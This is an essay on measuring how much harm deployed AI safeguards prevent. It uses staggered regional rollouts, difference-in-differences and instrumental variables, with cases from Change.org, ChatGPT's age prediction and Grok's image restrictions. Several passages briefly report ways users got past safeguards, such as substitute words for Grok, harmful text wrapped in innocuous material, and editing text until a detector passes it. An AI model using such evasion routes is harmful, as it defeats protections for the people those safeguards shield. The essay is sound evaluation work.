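# Estimating an AI safeguard's effect from its staggered regional rollout, with pre-rollout harm rates as a check

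## Background: why a safeguard's effect is hard to measure in use

A safeguard is a measure that a developer adds to a deployed AI product to reduce harmful use or harmful output. Examples include a classifier that screens requests, an age check, and a block on editing photographs of real people. In a staggered regional rollout, some regions get the safeguard weeks or months before others. Until the later regions get it, the developer can observe how harm develops there without it and use the comparison to estimate how much harm the safeguard prevented in the earlier regions.

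A safeguard's effect is the difference between the harm rate in a region with the safeguard in place and the rate the same region would have had in the same weeks without it. A harm rate is the number of harmful events per 100,000 conversations (or per user) in a given region and period. A developer can observe the first rate but not the second, however carefully it measures the first. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, between February 19 and March 27, 2026. They examined about 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image, and estimated that 2.94% to 3.05% of these yielded a sexualized image of a real person made without consent. A prevalence study like this one measures the level of harm, but it cannot show how much higher that level would have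 been with fewer restrictions on Grok, or how much lower with more.

### What tests before release leave out

Developers test safeguards before release, typically by sending prompts to the product and scoring the responses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these benchmarks, which score a model's outputs against a fixed test set, from randomized trials, which assign people to different conditions and measure the effect on their behaviour. A benchmark score holds for the prompts the testers chose. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), the same safeguards protected most models far less once the testers wrapped the harmful material in innocuous text. The score also depends on how the developer connects the safeguard to the product. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025),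 a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compared blocking a harmful prompt, passing it on with a warning to the model, and rewriting the model's answer. A more accurate classifier improved safety but did not by itself ensure both safety and usefulness.

Better test prompts would narrow this gap but not close it, because real users react to a safeguard. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents on X in which users had used substitute words to get past Grok's restrictions. The reaction can even reverse the intended effect. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a detector for AI-written text makes some users rely on AI more. They edit the text until it passes, and then benefit from whatever the model does better than they do. The result is theoretical and may not apply to most safeguards, but a test that feeds a fixed set of texts to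 the detector would miss the effect entirely.

Some developers may try to estimate a safeguard's effect in use with a model of user behaviour. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to do this. Testers first find out how long a user would need to find holes in the safeguards. The developer then estimates the risk in a world without the AI assistant and the risk from the assistant with no safeguards, and uses the test results to work out how far the extra effort would lower the second figure. There may be no better method before release, but the result is still a forecast, and it depends on a judgement about how many people give up when misuse takes longer. Developers can check that judgement against data from actual use.

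### Three comparisons from one rollout

Suppose a developer switches on a safeguard in early regions, while late regions go without it for a few more months. The numbers below are invented counts of harmful events per 100,000 conversations.

| Regions | Before the rollout | After the rollout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (safeguard on) | 40 | 31 | −9 |
| Late (safeguard not yet on) | 30 | 33 | +3 |
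| Early minus late | +10 | −2 | −12 |

These four rates give three estimates of the safeguard's effect. Comparing the early regions before and after the rollout gives −9. Comparing early with late regions after the rollout gives −2. Difference-in-differences, the change in one group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period, gives −9 − 3 = −12.

All three methods start from the early regions' observed rate of 31 and subtract a different estimate of what that rate would have been without the safeguard. The before-and-after comparison uses 40, which is right only if nothing else would have changed the harm rate. That is a strong assumption for an AI product, because the developer may update the model in the same month, a new method of misuse may spread, or school holidays may change who is using it. Comparing regions after the rollout uses 33, which assumes that early and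 late regions would have had equal rates, although the early regions' rate was 10 higher before the rollout. Difference-in-differences uses 43, the early regions' starting rate plus the rise of 3 in the late regions. This relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that early and late regions would have changed by the same amount without the rollout.

If the parallel-trends assumption holds, the safeguard prevented 12 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, and the before-and-after figure understates its effect by a quarter. That figure could just as easily have overstated the effect. If the late regions' rate had fallen from 30 to 21 over the same months, the difference-in-differences estimate would be zero, and none of the early regions' fall of 9 would be attributed to the safeguard.

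Parallel trends is a weaker assumption than the other two in one respect, because it allows both a fixed gap between regions and a shock common to all of them. But it still concerns a rate nobody can observe, the one the early regions would have had without the safeguard. It also depends on whether change is measured in events or as a proportion. If the early regions' rate would have risen by a tenth, as the late regions' did, rather than by the same 3 events, it would have reached 44 and the effect would be −13. In *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, a survey of these methods, Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024) consider parallel trends unlikely to hold over any extended period for a large number of units, and treat it as an approximation that may serve in a particular setting. This favours measuring a rollout's effect over a short window around the start date.

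### The rollout as an instrument

The figure of −12 is a rollout effect, meaning the change in a region's harm rate when the rollout reaches it, regardless of which users the safeguard covers. Coverage may be far from complete, because some users keep an old version of the app or reach the model through another company's product. Some users in the late regions may already have the safeguard from a pilot. Exposure, written D, records whether the safeguard covers a given conversation or user. The effect of exposure will be larger than the rollout effect if the rollout extends the safeguard to only part of a region.

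Comparing covered with uncovered conversations will not reveal the safeguard's effect, because people partly control whether they are covered. Those intent on misuse have the most reason to look for a way around the safeguard. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) describes the method's starting point in economics as this same problem, that people who choose to receive a treatment often differ from those who do not.

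An instrument is a variable that changes exposure and affects harm only through that change. In a staggered rollout, the candidate instrument, Z, is whether the rollout has reached the region. Imbens gives the example of a flu vaccination experiment in which researchers sent reminder letters to randomly chosen doctors. Among the 2,861 patients in the records, vaccinated and unvaccinated patients went to hospital for flu-related reasons at the same rate, 8.5%, which suggests that the vaccine did nothing. But doctors may have vaccinated their frailer patients first. Comparing patients by whether their doctor was sent a letter avoids this problem, because the letters were assigned at random. Among patients whose doctors were sent a letter, 31% were vaccinated and 7.8% went to hospital, compared with 19% and 9.3% among the other patients. Dividing the fall in hospital visits (1.5 percentage points)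 by the rise in vaccination (about 12 points) gives an effect of −12.5 points among patients who were vaccinated because of the letter. The standard error is 9 points, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Imbens adds that even this understates the uncertainty, because he had to ignore the grouping of patients by doctor. Grouping is a more serious problem in a study that groups millions of conversations into a few regions.

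*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993 working paper; journal article 1996) sets out the assumptions that give this ratio a causal meaning. Relevance is the easiest to check. The rollout has to change exposure substantially, or the estimate will be too imprecise to use. The change in exposure that the rollout causes is called the first stage, and a developer with good logs can measure it directly.

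Independence requires the instrument to be as good as random, and in particular unrelated to how much harm would have occurred without the safeguard (outcome independence). A developer violates this condition by sending a safeguard first to the regions where misuse is growing fastest. The invented example also fails it, since harm began at 40 in the early regions and 30 in the late ones. Combining the instrument with difference-in-differences relaxes the condition. The rollout timing may then be related to the level of harm, provided it is unrelated to how harm would have changed without the safeguard, which is again the parallel trends assumption.

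The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the rollout affects harm only through exposure to the safeguard. Imbens calls it the most critical and typically the most controversial of the assumptions. A doctor who gets a reminder letter might take other precautions against flu besides vaccinating. Similarly, a developer might launch a safeguard together with a new model, a public warning or a larger moderation team, and any of these could lower the harm rate even in conversations not exposed to the safeguard. The ratio used to estimate the safeguard's effect would then include the effects of these other changes.

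Monotonicity means that the rollout never causes a user to leave the safeguard's coverage. A user who had joined a pilot voluntarily, then moved to an uncovered version of the product once the safeguard became compulsory, would violate it. According to Imbens, a few such users do little damage to the interpretation as long as far more people respond in the intended direction. All four assumptions also depend on the rollout in one region not changing harm in another, which fails if misuse moves across a border.

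Under these conditions, the ratio gives the exposure effect, which is the average effect among the compliers, the users or conversations that the safeguard covers because of the rollout. It does not measure the effect on people whom the safeguard still doesn't reach after the rollout. If the most determined misusers are among them, the exposure effect is little help in predicting what would happen if the developer extended the safeguard to these people.

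Researchers cannot test independence or exclusion directly because both concern outcomes that nobody observes, as Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*. They look instead for indirect signs of a violation, often with a negative control outcome, which should not be associated with a valid instrument, so any association is a warning. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) provided the framework for such controls, and the recent guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* still relies on it. In a rollout, the natural negative control outcome is the harm rate before the start date. It can reveal regions that were never comparable, but not a second change that began on the same day as the safeguard.

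### Published applications

Searches of preprints found no study of an AI model's safeguard that uses both a staggered rollout as the instrument and pre-rollout harm rates as the check. Developers may have run such analyses without publishing them. The evidence for the design therefore comes from research on the method and from the most similar applied cases.

The closest of these concerns a feature, not a safeguard. In 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay for a difference-in-differences analysis, after checking that the countries had followed parallel trends before the release. Access to the tool lengthened the median petition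 by about 54 words, or 49%, but did not make petitions more successful. The share that drew a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3). A safeguard may likewise change what a model writes, for example by increasing refusals, without changing the harm that follows.

The study also shows how a real rollout can differ from the textbook case. Change.org tested the tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. The researchers did not know which users or how many, so they excluded those weeks from their estimates. They also could not reliably tell who had used the tool, so they estimated the effect of access, which corresponds to a rollout effect, rather than the effect of use. A classifier they built did suggest that the tool had written more than half of the petitions by people with access. The main analysis used only Australia as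 a comparison country, but a second analysis that drew on New Zealand and India gave consistent results.

*When Less Is More* (2026) is closer in another way, because it follows a staggered rollout across dozens of units instead of four countries. An employer lowered its target for employees' use of an AI system from 200 queries to 100, at different times across 42 branches. The researchers tested whether a branch's characteristics and earlier AI use predicted when its target changed, and found no sign that they did (p = 0.67 in a joint test). The main outcomes also did not diverge before the change. Both results are reassuring about the timing, but a test with 42 branches could have missed a moderate relationship, and a developer that divides the world into a dozen regions would be even less likely to detect one.

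## Deciding whether a regional rollout can serve as an instrument

A regional rollout is useful as an instrument when it covers only some of a region's conversations. For example, users may have to opt in or update the app, the classifier may work in only a few languages, or the developer may exempt business accounts. If the developer instead runs the classifier on its own servers and switches it on for all of a region's traffic on one day, coverage goes from 0 to 100%. The first stage is then 1, so the effect of the rollout equals the effect of coverage, and plain difference-in-differences is enough.

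Besides the instrument Z and exposure D, a study needs an outcome Y, which is 1 if a conversation contains a harmful event and 0 otherwise. The harm rate is the average of Y multiplied by 100,000. Z is the same for everyone in a region in a given week, while D can differ between two people in the same household. If a study counts users instead of conversations, D and Y describe one user in one week.

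### Rollout effect or exposure effect

The invented rollout in the background section had a rollout effect of −12 harmful events per 100,000 conversations. Suppose the developer's logs show that coverage rose from 0 to 60% of conversations in the early regions and stayed at 0 in the late ones. The first stage is then 0.6, and:

exposure effect = rollout effect ÷ first stage = −12 ÷ 0.6 = −20

The safeguard prevented 20 harmful events per 100,000 conversations newly covered by the rollout. If a pilot had already covered 10% of conversations everywhere, the rollout would have increased coverage in the early regions by only 50 percentage points, and the exposure effect would be −24 events per 100,000.

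A developer deciding whether to switch the safeguard on in the late regions needs the rollout effect, provided it expects similar coverage there. That estimate should include people who never update their app, because the late regions have such people too. The exposure effect is better for judging the safeguard itself, for instance when comparing it with another safeguard that reached a different share of users.

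Estimating the rollout effect also requires fewer assumptions. Suppose that on the launch date the developer sends users a warning about misuse. The estimate then combines the effects of the safeguard and the warning, which is still enough to judge whether the launch reduced harm.

The warning's contribution is an error in the exposure effect, and dividing by the first stage magnifies it. If the warning alone prevents 2 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, the exposure effect is 3.3 events too large with a first stage of 0.6. With a first stage of 0.1 it is 20 events too large, which would double the true effect in the example. Researchers should therefore always report the rollout effect and the first stage, and add the exposure effect only if they can defend the exclusion restriction, which takes a very good argument when the first stage is as small as 0.1.

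### Why exposure means coverage, not blocking

Counting a conversation as exposed only if the safeguard blocked it makes the instrument invalid, even though logs record blocks reliably and a block looks like the moment when the safeguard works. A user may stop asking after two refusals, or may never try after reading about the classifier. In both cases the safeguard prevents harm without blocking the conversation in which the harm would have occurred. The rollout then reduces harm by a route that does not pass through D, which violates the exclusion restriction.

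Suppose the safeguard prevents 12 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, 8 by blocking a request and 4 because users have given up. If it blocks nothing else, the first stage under the blocking definition is 8 per 100,000, and the ratio is −1.5 harmful events per blocked conversation, which is impossible because each conversation counts for at most one event. The mistake is harder to notice with a real classifier, which also blocks harmless requests. If it blocked 100 conversations per 100,000 to catch those 8, the ratio would be a plausible −0.12, although the true effect of blocking would be −0.08 events per blocked conversation.

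Defining D as coverage solves the problem for people the safeguard always covers, whether it blocks them, discourages them or does nothing to them, but not for people who move in and out of coverage. For example, someone may use an up-to-date app on a phone and an old version on a tablet, and a refusal on the phone may discourage a second attempt on the tablet. If D describes conversations, the safeguard has then prevented harm in an uncovered conversation. Setting D to 1 for any user the safeguard covered at least once that week avoids this, because the same person counts as exposed all week.

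In general, D should be broad enough to include everyone whose behaviour the safeguard could change. Broadening D makes the average effect smaller, because the exposed group then includes conversations that the safeguard never touched. Publicity about a safeguard may also deter people it does not cover at all, and no definition of coverage will include them. In that case, the developer can still report a rollout effect, but not an exposure effect.

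### The Change.org study: access or use

Change.org's AI writing tool had only partial coverage, because users with access could ignore it. Corpus and colleagues had no internal company data, so they downloaded about 1.5 million petitions posted from January 2022 to December 2024. They based their main analysis on 361,635 English-language petitions from four countries. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access from October 2, 2023. The comparison with Australia stops on December 15, shortly before Australians got the tool. Australia supplied only 20,243 of the petitions, or less than 6%.

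The main model is a standard regression for difference-in-differences. For country c in week t, and with Z for access to the tool:

Y(c,t) = α(c) + λ(t) + β · Z(c,t) + ε(c,t)

Here Y is a weekly summary for each country, such as the median length of its petitions or the share that drew a comment within 30 days. α(c) absorbs fixed differences between countries, λ(t) absorbs any shock that hits all four countries equally in the same week, and ε(c,t) is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the rollout effect. A second version of the model estimates a separate effect for each week, measured against the last week before Change.org began testing the tool. This shows whether the effect grows or fades, and whether outcomes in the countries were already diverging before testing began. The main regression draws on 279,131 petitions but has only 304 data points, one for each of four countries in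 each of 76 weeks.

Access made petitions longer and their vocabulary more varied, with a standard measure of diversity rising by 6%. It also made them harder to read, and the median petition required about one and a half more years of schooling. Petitions became more alike, as the average similarity between two from the same country and week rose by 23%. Graduate students rated a sample of 417 petitions and gave those written after the launch higher marks for writing quality (3.43 against 2.73 on a five-point scale), though this was a simple before-and-after comparison.

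Although the tool improved the writing, the study found no sign that it helped petitions succeed. Besides the small and uncertain fall in comments, the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 percentage points. It is unclear whether this second fall is real, because the result depends on how the errors are grouped. The main analysis groups them by month and gives p = 0.001. Grouping them by country, the level at which Change.org gave access, gives a 95% confidence interval from −11.6 to 1.0, which may be too narrow because there are only four countries. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the tool hurt petitions.

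The researchers also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access between their first and second petitions, the odds of a comment were 25% lower for the second. But second petitions also tended to do worse among people who had no access for either, and the difference between the two groups was well within the margin of error. A study that follows the same users to measure a safeguard's effect would also need a comparison group, because people who misuse a product once may do so less the next month even without the safeguard.

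Two countries may be comparable for one outcome but not for another. Australia and the early countries had parallel trends in text features and petition success, and a test using a false launch date in October 2022 found no significant effects on either. Their pre-launch trends in the number of people writing petitions differed, so for that outcome the researchers dropped difference-in-differences and compared actual numbers with a forecast from pre-launch data. They found no clear change (−354 users, 95% credible interval −2,167 to 1,263). A developer may similarly find that its regions are comparable for fraud but not for sexualized images.

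The second analysis added New Zealand and India as comparison countries. Their earlier trends did not match those of the early countries, so the researchers used the synthetic control method, which weights the comparison countries so that their average closely follows the treated country before the launch. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the launch. The researchers estimated it separately for the United States, Canada and Britain. The results agreed with the main analysis, which makes it less likely that the findings reflect something peculiar to Australia, though Australia was still one of only three comparison countries.

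Corpus and colleagues estimated the effect of access rather than use because they could not measure use reliably. Their classifier labelled 99% of a test set correctly, but it flagged 8.8% of petitions from early 2022 as AI-written, before ChatGPT existed. In the week of December 11, 2023, it flagged 67.9% of petitions in the countries with access and 27.7% in Australia, which did not have access. Many of the Australian petitions had probably been written with ChatGPT or another outside tool.

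The first stage therefore depends on what D means. If D is writing with any AI tool, the gap between the countries is about 40 percentage points. If D is writing with Change.org's own tool, usage is zero in Australia and unknown elsewhere. If the 40-point gap is right, the exposure effect on the share of petitions with a comment would be −2.5 ÷ 0.40, or about −6 percentage points. The interval would be about −16 to +3, without accounting for the classifier's mistakes.

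Corpus and colleagues do not make this calculation, and one of their hypotheses gives a reason to distrust it. They suggest that readers may support a petition less if they suspect AI wrote it, but the site did not tell readers which petitions were written with the tool. If readers also suspected petitions that people had written unaided, access to the tool would have affected petitions written without it, and the exclusion restriction would fail. A developer studying its own safeguard can measure coverage much better than outside researchers could measure use of the writing tool, but it has no such advantage in measuring effects on people the safeguard does not cover.

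### Why each region got its date

Two Change.org employees told the researchers that internal logistics caused Australia's delay. It is hard to find a better reason short of random assignment, because a company's logistics have little to do with how Australian petitions were about to change. Corpus and colleagues add that changes in AI legislation may also have contributed to the delay. This would matter more if the same laws changed how people used the site.

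Other reasons for choosing a region's rollout date cause more serious problems. If a developer starts with regions where the harm rate has just jumped from 30 to 40, and half of that jump would have faded without any safeguard, difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute that drop of 5 to the safeguard. If the developer starts with regions whose languages the classifier handles best, the estimate may be correct for those regions but too optimistic for the rest.

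Four questions cover most of what can go wrong.

| Question | What it bears on | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the order, and what did they know about harm? | Outcome independence, parallel trends | Dated planning documents and the harm figures available at the time |
| What else changed, on that day or later in the study? | Exclusion restriction, parallel trends | Release notes, model versions, moderation staffing and legal changes, by region |
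| Did users know beforehand? | Whether the period before the rollout is a fair baseline | Announcements, press reports and daily counts of attempted misuse |
| How far did exposure really move? | Relevance, monotonicity | Weekly coverage in every region, including pilots and exemptions |

The documents explaining the rollout order should date from before the launch, because people asked a year later may remember a simpler reason than the real one. These documents matter most when the decision-makers had seen regional harm figures. A developer that chose the order without such figures cannot have picked regions because harm had recently spiked there, though its early and late regions may still differ by chance.

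The product will almost certainly change during a study that lasts months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the length of a trial. Few developers will freeze a commercial product, but they can log which version handled each conversation and check that early and late regions switched at the same time. On Change.org, the model and prompt stayed the same throughout the eleven-week study. When the company briefly used a different model in mid-2024, petitions became noticeably shorter. If it had made that switch in one country during the study, the change in length could easily have been mistaken for an effect of access.

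A change that reaches all regions on the same day is less of a problem, unless its effect differs between them. For example, a new model that makes misuse easier may raise harm less where the safeguard is already on. The estimate then combines the safeguard's effects under the old and new models.

Advance notice can bias the estimate either way. Some users may rush to misuse the product before the safeguard arrives, which raises the baseline and exaggerates the later fall. Others may leave early, which hides part of the effect. Change.org did not advertise its tool on the home page during the study, and people discovered it only after starting a petition. Few are therefore likely to have delayed a petition to wait for it, but safeguards often get more publicity.

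A launch announcement is poor evidence for the last question. The developer needs to measure coverage in both the early and late regions, because the first stage is the difference between their changes in coverage. It should also look for users who lost coverage when the rollout reached their region.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, from signals such as the account's age, the hours of use and the user's stated age. If the model estimates that the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and some other content. The European Union was to follow "in the coming weeks", a delay meant to account for regional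 requirements.

It took much longer. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) still said that age prediction would come to the EU soon. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no EU launch between June 25 and October 30. By November, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* made no exception for the EU. It also told users in Italy that verifying their age would exempt them from age prediction, which implies that the system was running there. The EU launch therefore probably fell between May and November 2026, but none of these documents gives the date. OpenAI can look it up in its own records, but outside researchers can't, so they can use the January launch but not the European one.

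D is harder to define here than for a classifier that screens every request, but the most useful definition is probably whether the protections for minors apply to an account. Many accounts were then exposed before the rollout, because anyone who gave an age under 18 at sign-up already had additional safeguards. The rollout added minors who had not given their real age and adults whom the model mistook for minors. An exposure effect would average over both groups, although OpenAI set out to protect only the first.

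Adults placed in the second group can leave it by verifying their age, and those who most want the restricted content have the most reason to do so. Predictions also change over time, so the same account can be exposed one month and not the next. A study would need each account's weekly status.

Monotonicity may also fail for some users. According to the help page, an account leaves the teen experience if ChatGPT determines that the user is an adult. If this applies to people who gave a younger age at sign-up, the rollout removed protections from some of them. There are probably few such accounts, but OpenAI could count them.

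A teenager who learns to pass as an adult is a harder case, because the rollout has changed the teenager's behaviour without protecting the account. Counting an account as exposed whenever the model assesses it would deal with this. But most of those accounts belong to adults for whom nothing changed, so the effect per exposed account would be tiny.

It is fairly reassuring that OpenAI attributed the EU's later date to regional requirements, and that nothing in its announcement suggests it delayed the rollout there because harm to minors was lower or falling. But a single decision covered all 27 member states, so the study has one late group rather than 27. Anything else that happened across the EU at the same time could be mistaken for the effect of not having age prediction.

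ChatGPT differed in the EU in several other ways. OpenAI's release notes show that features often arrive there late. In July 2026, EU users could not publish websites made with ChatGPT when users elsewhere could, and in September OpenAI withheld its always-on agents from Pro users in the European Economic Area. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the same area in July, which let people use it without an account and therefore without the account history that age prediction relies on. On August 31, the EU placed ChatGPT under the stricter tier of its Digital Services Act. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), the company had four months to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to users' well-being. Complying could reduce harm in the late region specifically.

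The safeguard also changed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, accounts with a predicted or stated age under 18 began moving on August 18 to a new version of the product with stronger protections and more parental controls. An exposed account in September therefore received a different safeguard from one in February, and a single estimate covering both months would not measure the effect of either version.

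The rollout might also affect harm by changing access to adult content. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company introduced the system as it prepared to allow such content. If OpenAI allowed it only where age prediction was running, minors whom the model misclassified as adults might see more of it than before. The rollout would then increase harm among accounts that the safeguard never protected, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

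These considerations favour a short study covering the first months of 2026, before the summer's changes. Britain would be a useful early region to compare with EU countries, because the January announcement excluded only the EU, and Britain's school terms and time zone are closer to those of its neighbours than American ones are. However, British online safety law differs from the EU's and would need the same scrutiny. The announcement does not include how many accounts changed status or how quickly, so OpenAI would have to establish the first stage from its logs before deciding whether to report anything beyond a rollout effect.

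### Grok's image restrictions

X's restrictions on Grok are a much weaker candidate. On January 14, 2026, after an international backlash over sexualized images of women and children, X announced three measures together in a statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). A worldwide block stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A paywall limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers. A geoblock stopped all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in jurisdictions where this is illegal.

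Only the geoblock can serve as a regional instrument. X announced the worldwide block and the paywall for every region at once, so no late regions can show what would have happened without them. Comparing subscribers with other users would not help, because people choose whether to subscribe, and some may subscribe to get the restricted feature. Comparing places with and without the geoblock would estimate only what it added to the other two measures. If the worldwide block worked well, the geoblock may have had little left to prevent, so an estimate near zero would not mean that restricting Grok had no effect.

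Actual coverage was also much narrower than the announcement suggested. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) describes checks by the Associated Press the next morning. Free users could still edit images with a button on X, and on the separate Grok website and app. A free account based in California could still generate images of people in bikinis. The same person could therefore be restricted on one route but not another. A study that treated everyone as exposed from January 14 would overstate the first stage and so underestimate the effect of exposure.

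X geoblocked places where the images were already illegal, rather than choosing places by their recent harm rates, which slightly strengthens the design. But the company acted in response to a surge in misuse, and surges tend to subside. If the surge was larger where the images were illegal, or if the public reaction there was stronger, harm would have fallen faster in those places even without the geoblock. Checking this requires harm rates from before January 14, and the data in the prevalence study by Fontana and colleagues begin on February 19.

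The exclusion restriction is even harder to defend. Indonesia blocked Grok entirely on January 10, and Malaysia followed the next day. Ofcom, the British media regulator, announced an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on the same day as X's restrictions. The EU was also looking into possible violations, and France and India had issued warnings. People who had been making such images now had reason to fear prosecution even if Grok still allowed them, and the fear was probably greatest where the images were illegal, which is also where the geoblock applied.

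Excluding Indonesia and Malaysia would deal with the two national bans, but not with the investigations. Testing for other changes made on the launch date would not help either, because those changes are already known and there are too many to separate. At best, a regional comparison could estimate the combined effect of the geoblock and legal pressure, beyond any effect of the worldwide measures. To isolate the geoblock's effect, X would have had to introduce it some weeks after the other measures and in a regional order unrelated to the complaints, which was hardly feasible while governments were demanding immediate action.

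## Measuring harm and exposure

Both the rollout effect and the exposure effect depend on what the developer counts as a harmful event. The developer can count harmful requests, harmful outputs or harm in the world, and a safeguard may reduce one of these without reducing the others.

### Requests, outputs and harm in the world

A harmful request is an attempt to misuse the product, whether or not it succeeds. Even a safeguard that blocks every harmful answer may leave the number of requests unchanged, or increase it if users try again after a refusal. If requests fall, the safeguard may have deterred people, or they may have stopped using the product or found wording that the developer's measurement misses.

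For some harms, a drop in requests would not show that people are better off. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If such messages became rarer after a rollout, people in distress might have stopped mentioning these thoughts to ChatGPT. OpenAI measured the replies separately, and estimated that those falling short of its self-harm guidelines became 65% less common after it updated the model and added safeguards.

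Harmful outputs are usually the best main outcome, because most safeguards act on them directly and the developer logs them. The developer should measure what users received, since a filter that withholds an answer after the model has written it doesn't change the raw output. A fall in harmful outputs means that the product gave less harmful help, but not necessarily that fewer people came to harm, because misusers may have found the same help elsewhere or might never have acted on it.

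Real-world harm matters most but is the hardest to count. A fraud victim rarely knows which chatbot wrote the message, and a police report may come months later. Conversations contain some traces of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that such distortion had happened in 0.048%. The paper treats the second figure as a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never come back to report it. A safeguard could worsen this undercount by ending risky conversations sooner. Users would then have less opportunity to mention what they did, so measured harm could fall even if real harm did not.

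User reports are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, found only a weak correlation at Pinterest between confirmed reports and the share of views that went to violating content. One reason they give is that some users do not report content they were looking for. Someone misusing a chatbot similarly has little reason to report the result.

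### Choosing a denominator

A harm rate can change because the number of conversations changes. The invented region below starts with 1 million conversations a week.

| After the rollout | Harmful events | Conversations | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 400 | 1,000,000 | 40 |
| A fifth of ordinary use disappears | 400 | about 800,000 | 50 |
| A quarter of misuse disappears | 300 | about 1,000,000 | 30 |

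The remaining conversations are no safer in either of the last two rows. Ordinary users might leave because the safeguard refuses harmless requests, and the rise to 50 would then make a safeguard that prevents no harm appear to increase it. The fall to 30 may be a real benefit, but only if the misusers have stopped rather than moved to another product.

Researchers should report the number of harmful events and the number of conversations alongside the rate, and estimate the rollout's effect on all three. They can also fix the denominator in advance, for example by dividing each week's harmful events by the number of users active in the region in the month before the launch. This denominator doesn't change when people leave. But a region where use is growing quickly will show rising harm, so a fixed denominator works best in a short study.

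The harm rate also depends on whether it is measured per user, per conversation or per message. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a ratio of seven to one. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%, a ratio of five to one. No fixed factor converts one rate into the other, and a safeguard can change the ratio between them. If a user gets five refusals before a sixth attempt succeeds, the five harmless replies lower the rate per message. A rate per user avoids this problem, but it does not change if a user goes from ten harmful events a week to one.

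### Logging exposure before the rollout arrives

If a developer adds the log field that records coverage in the same release as the safeguard, late regions will have no entries before their launch, and analysts may read the blanks as "not covered". This would be wrong for pilot users and anyone else who received the safeguard early. It is better to start logging in every region some weeks before the first launch, and to record each conversation as covered, not covered or unknown. The developer should also assign each account to a region before the launch and keep it there. Otherwise, someone misusing the system who connects through a late region to avoid the safeguard would add harm to the comparison group.

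A second entry should record whether the safeguard would cover the conversation if the rollout had reached its region, given the app version, language and account type. Researchers can then estimate how much coverage to expect in the late regions and compare similar conversations across regions. They should select those conversations by the pre-launch characteristics of the accounts, because some users in early regions may keep an old version of the app to avoid the safeguard.

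If the safeguard is a classifier, the developer can also run it silently in late regions and log what it would have blocked. Those conversations still count as unexposed if users notice no difference. But if staff ban accounts because of the silent flags, the late regions have received part of the safeguard. Ignoring flags for serious harm may be hard to defend, so the developer should decide before the launch which flags staff will act on, and apply the same rule in every region.

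### Harm rates that developers have published

OpenAI has published the most detailed rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) labelled replies from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table gives violations of OpenAI's content rules per 100,000 replies for the reasoning version of each model.

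| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The harassment rate more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a model update can easily hide a safeguard's effect. In the median category, rates also varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A single week before the safeguard's launch is therefore a poor baseline.

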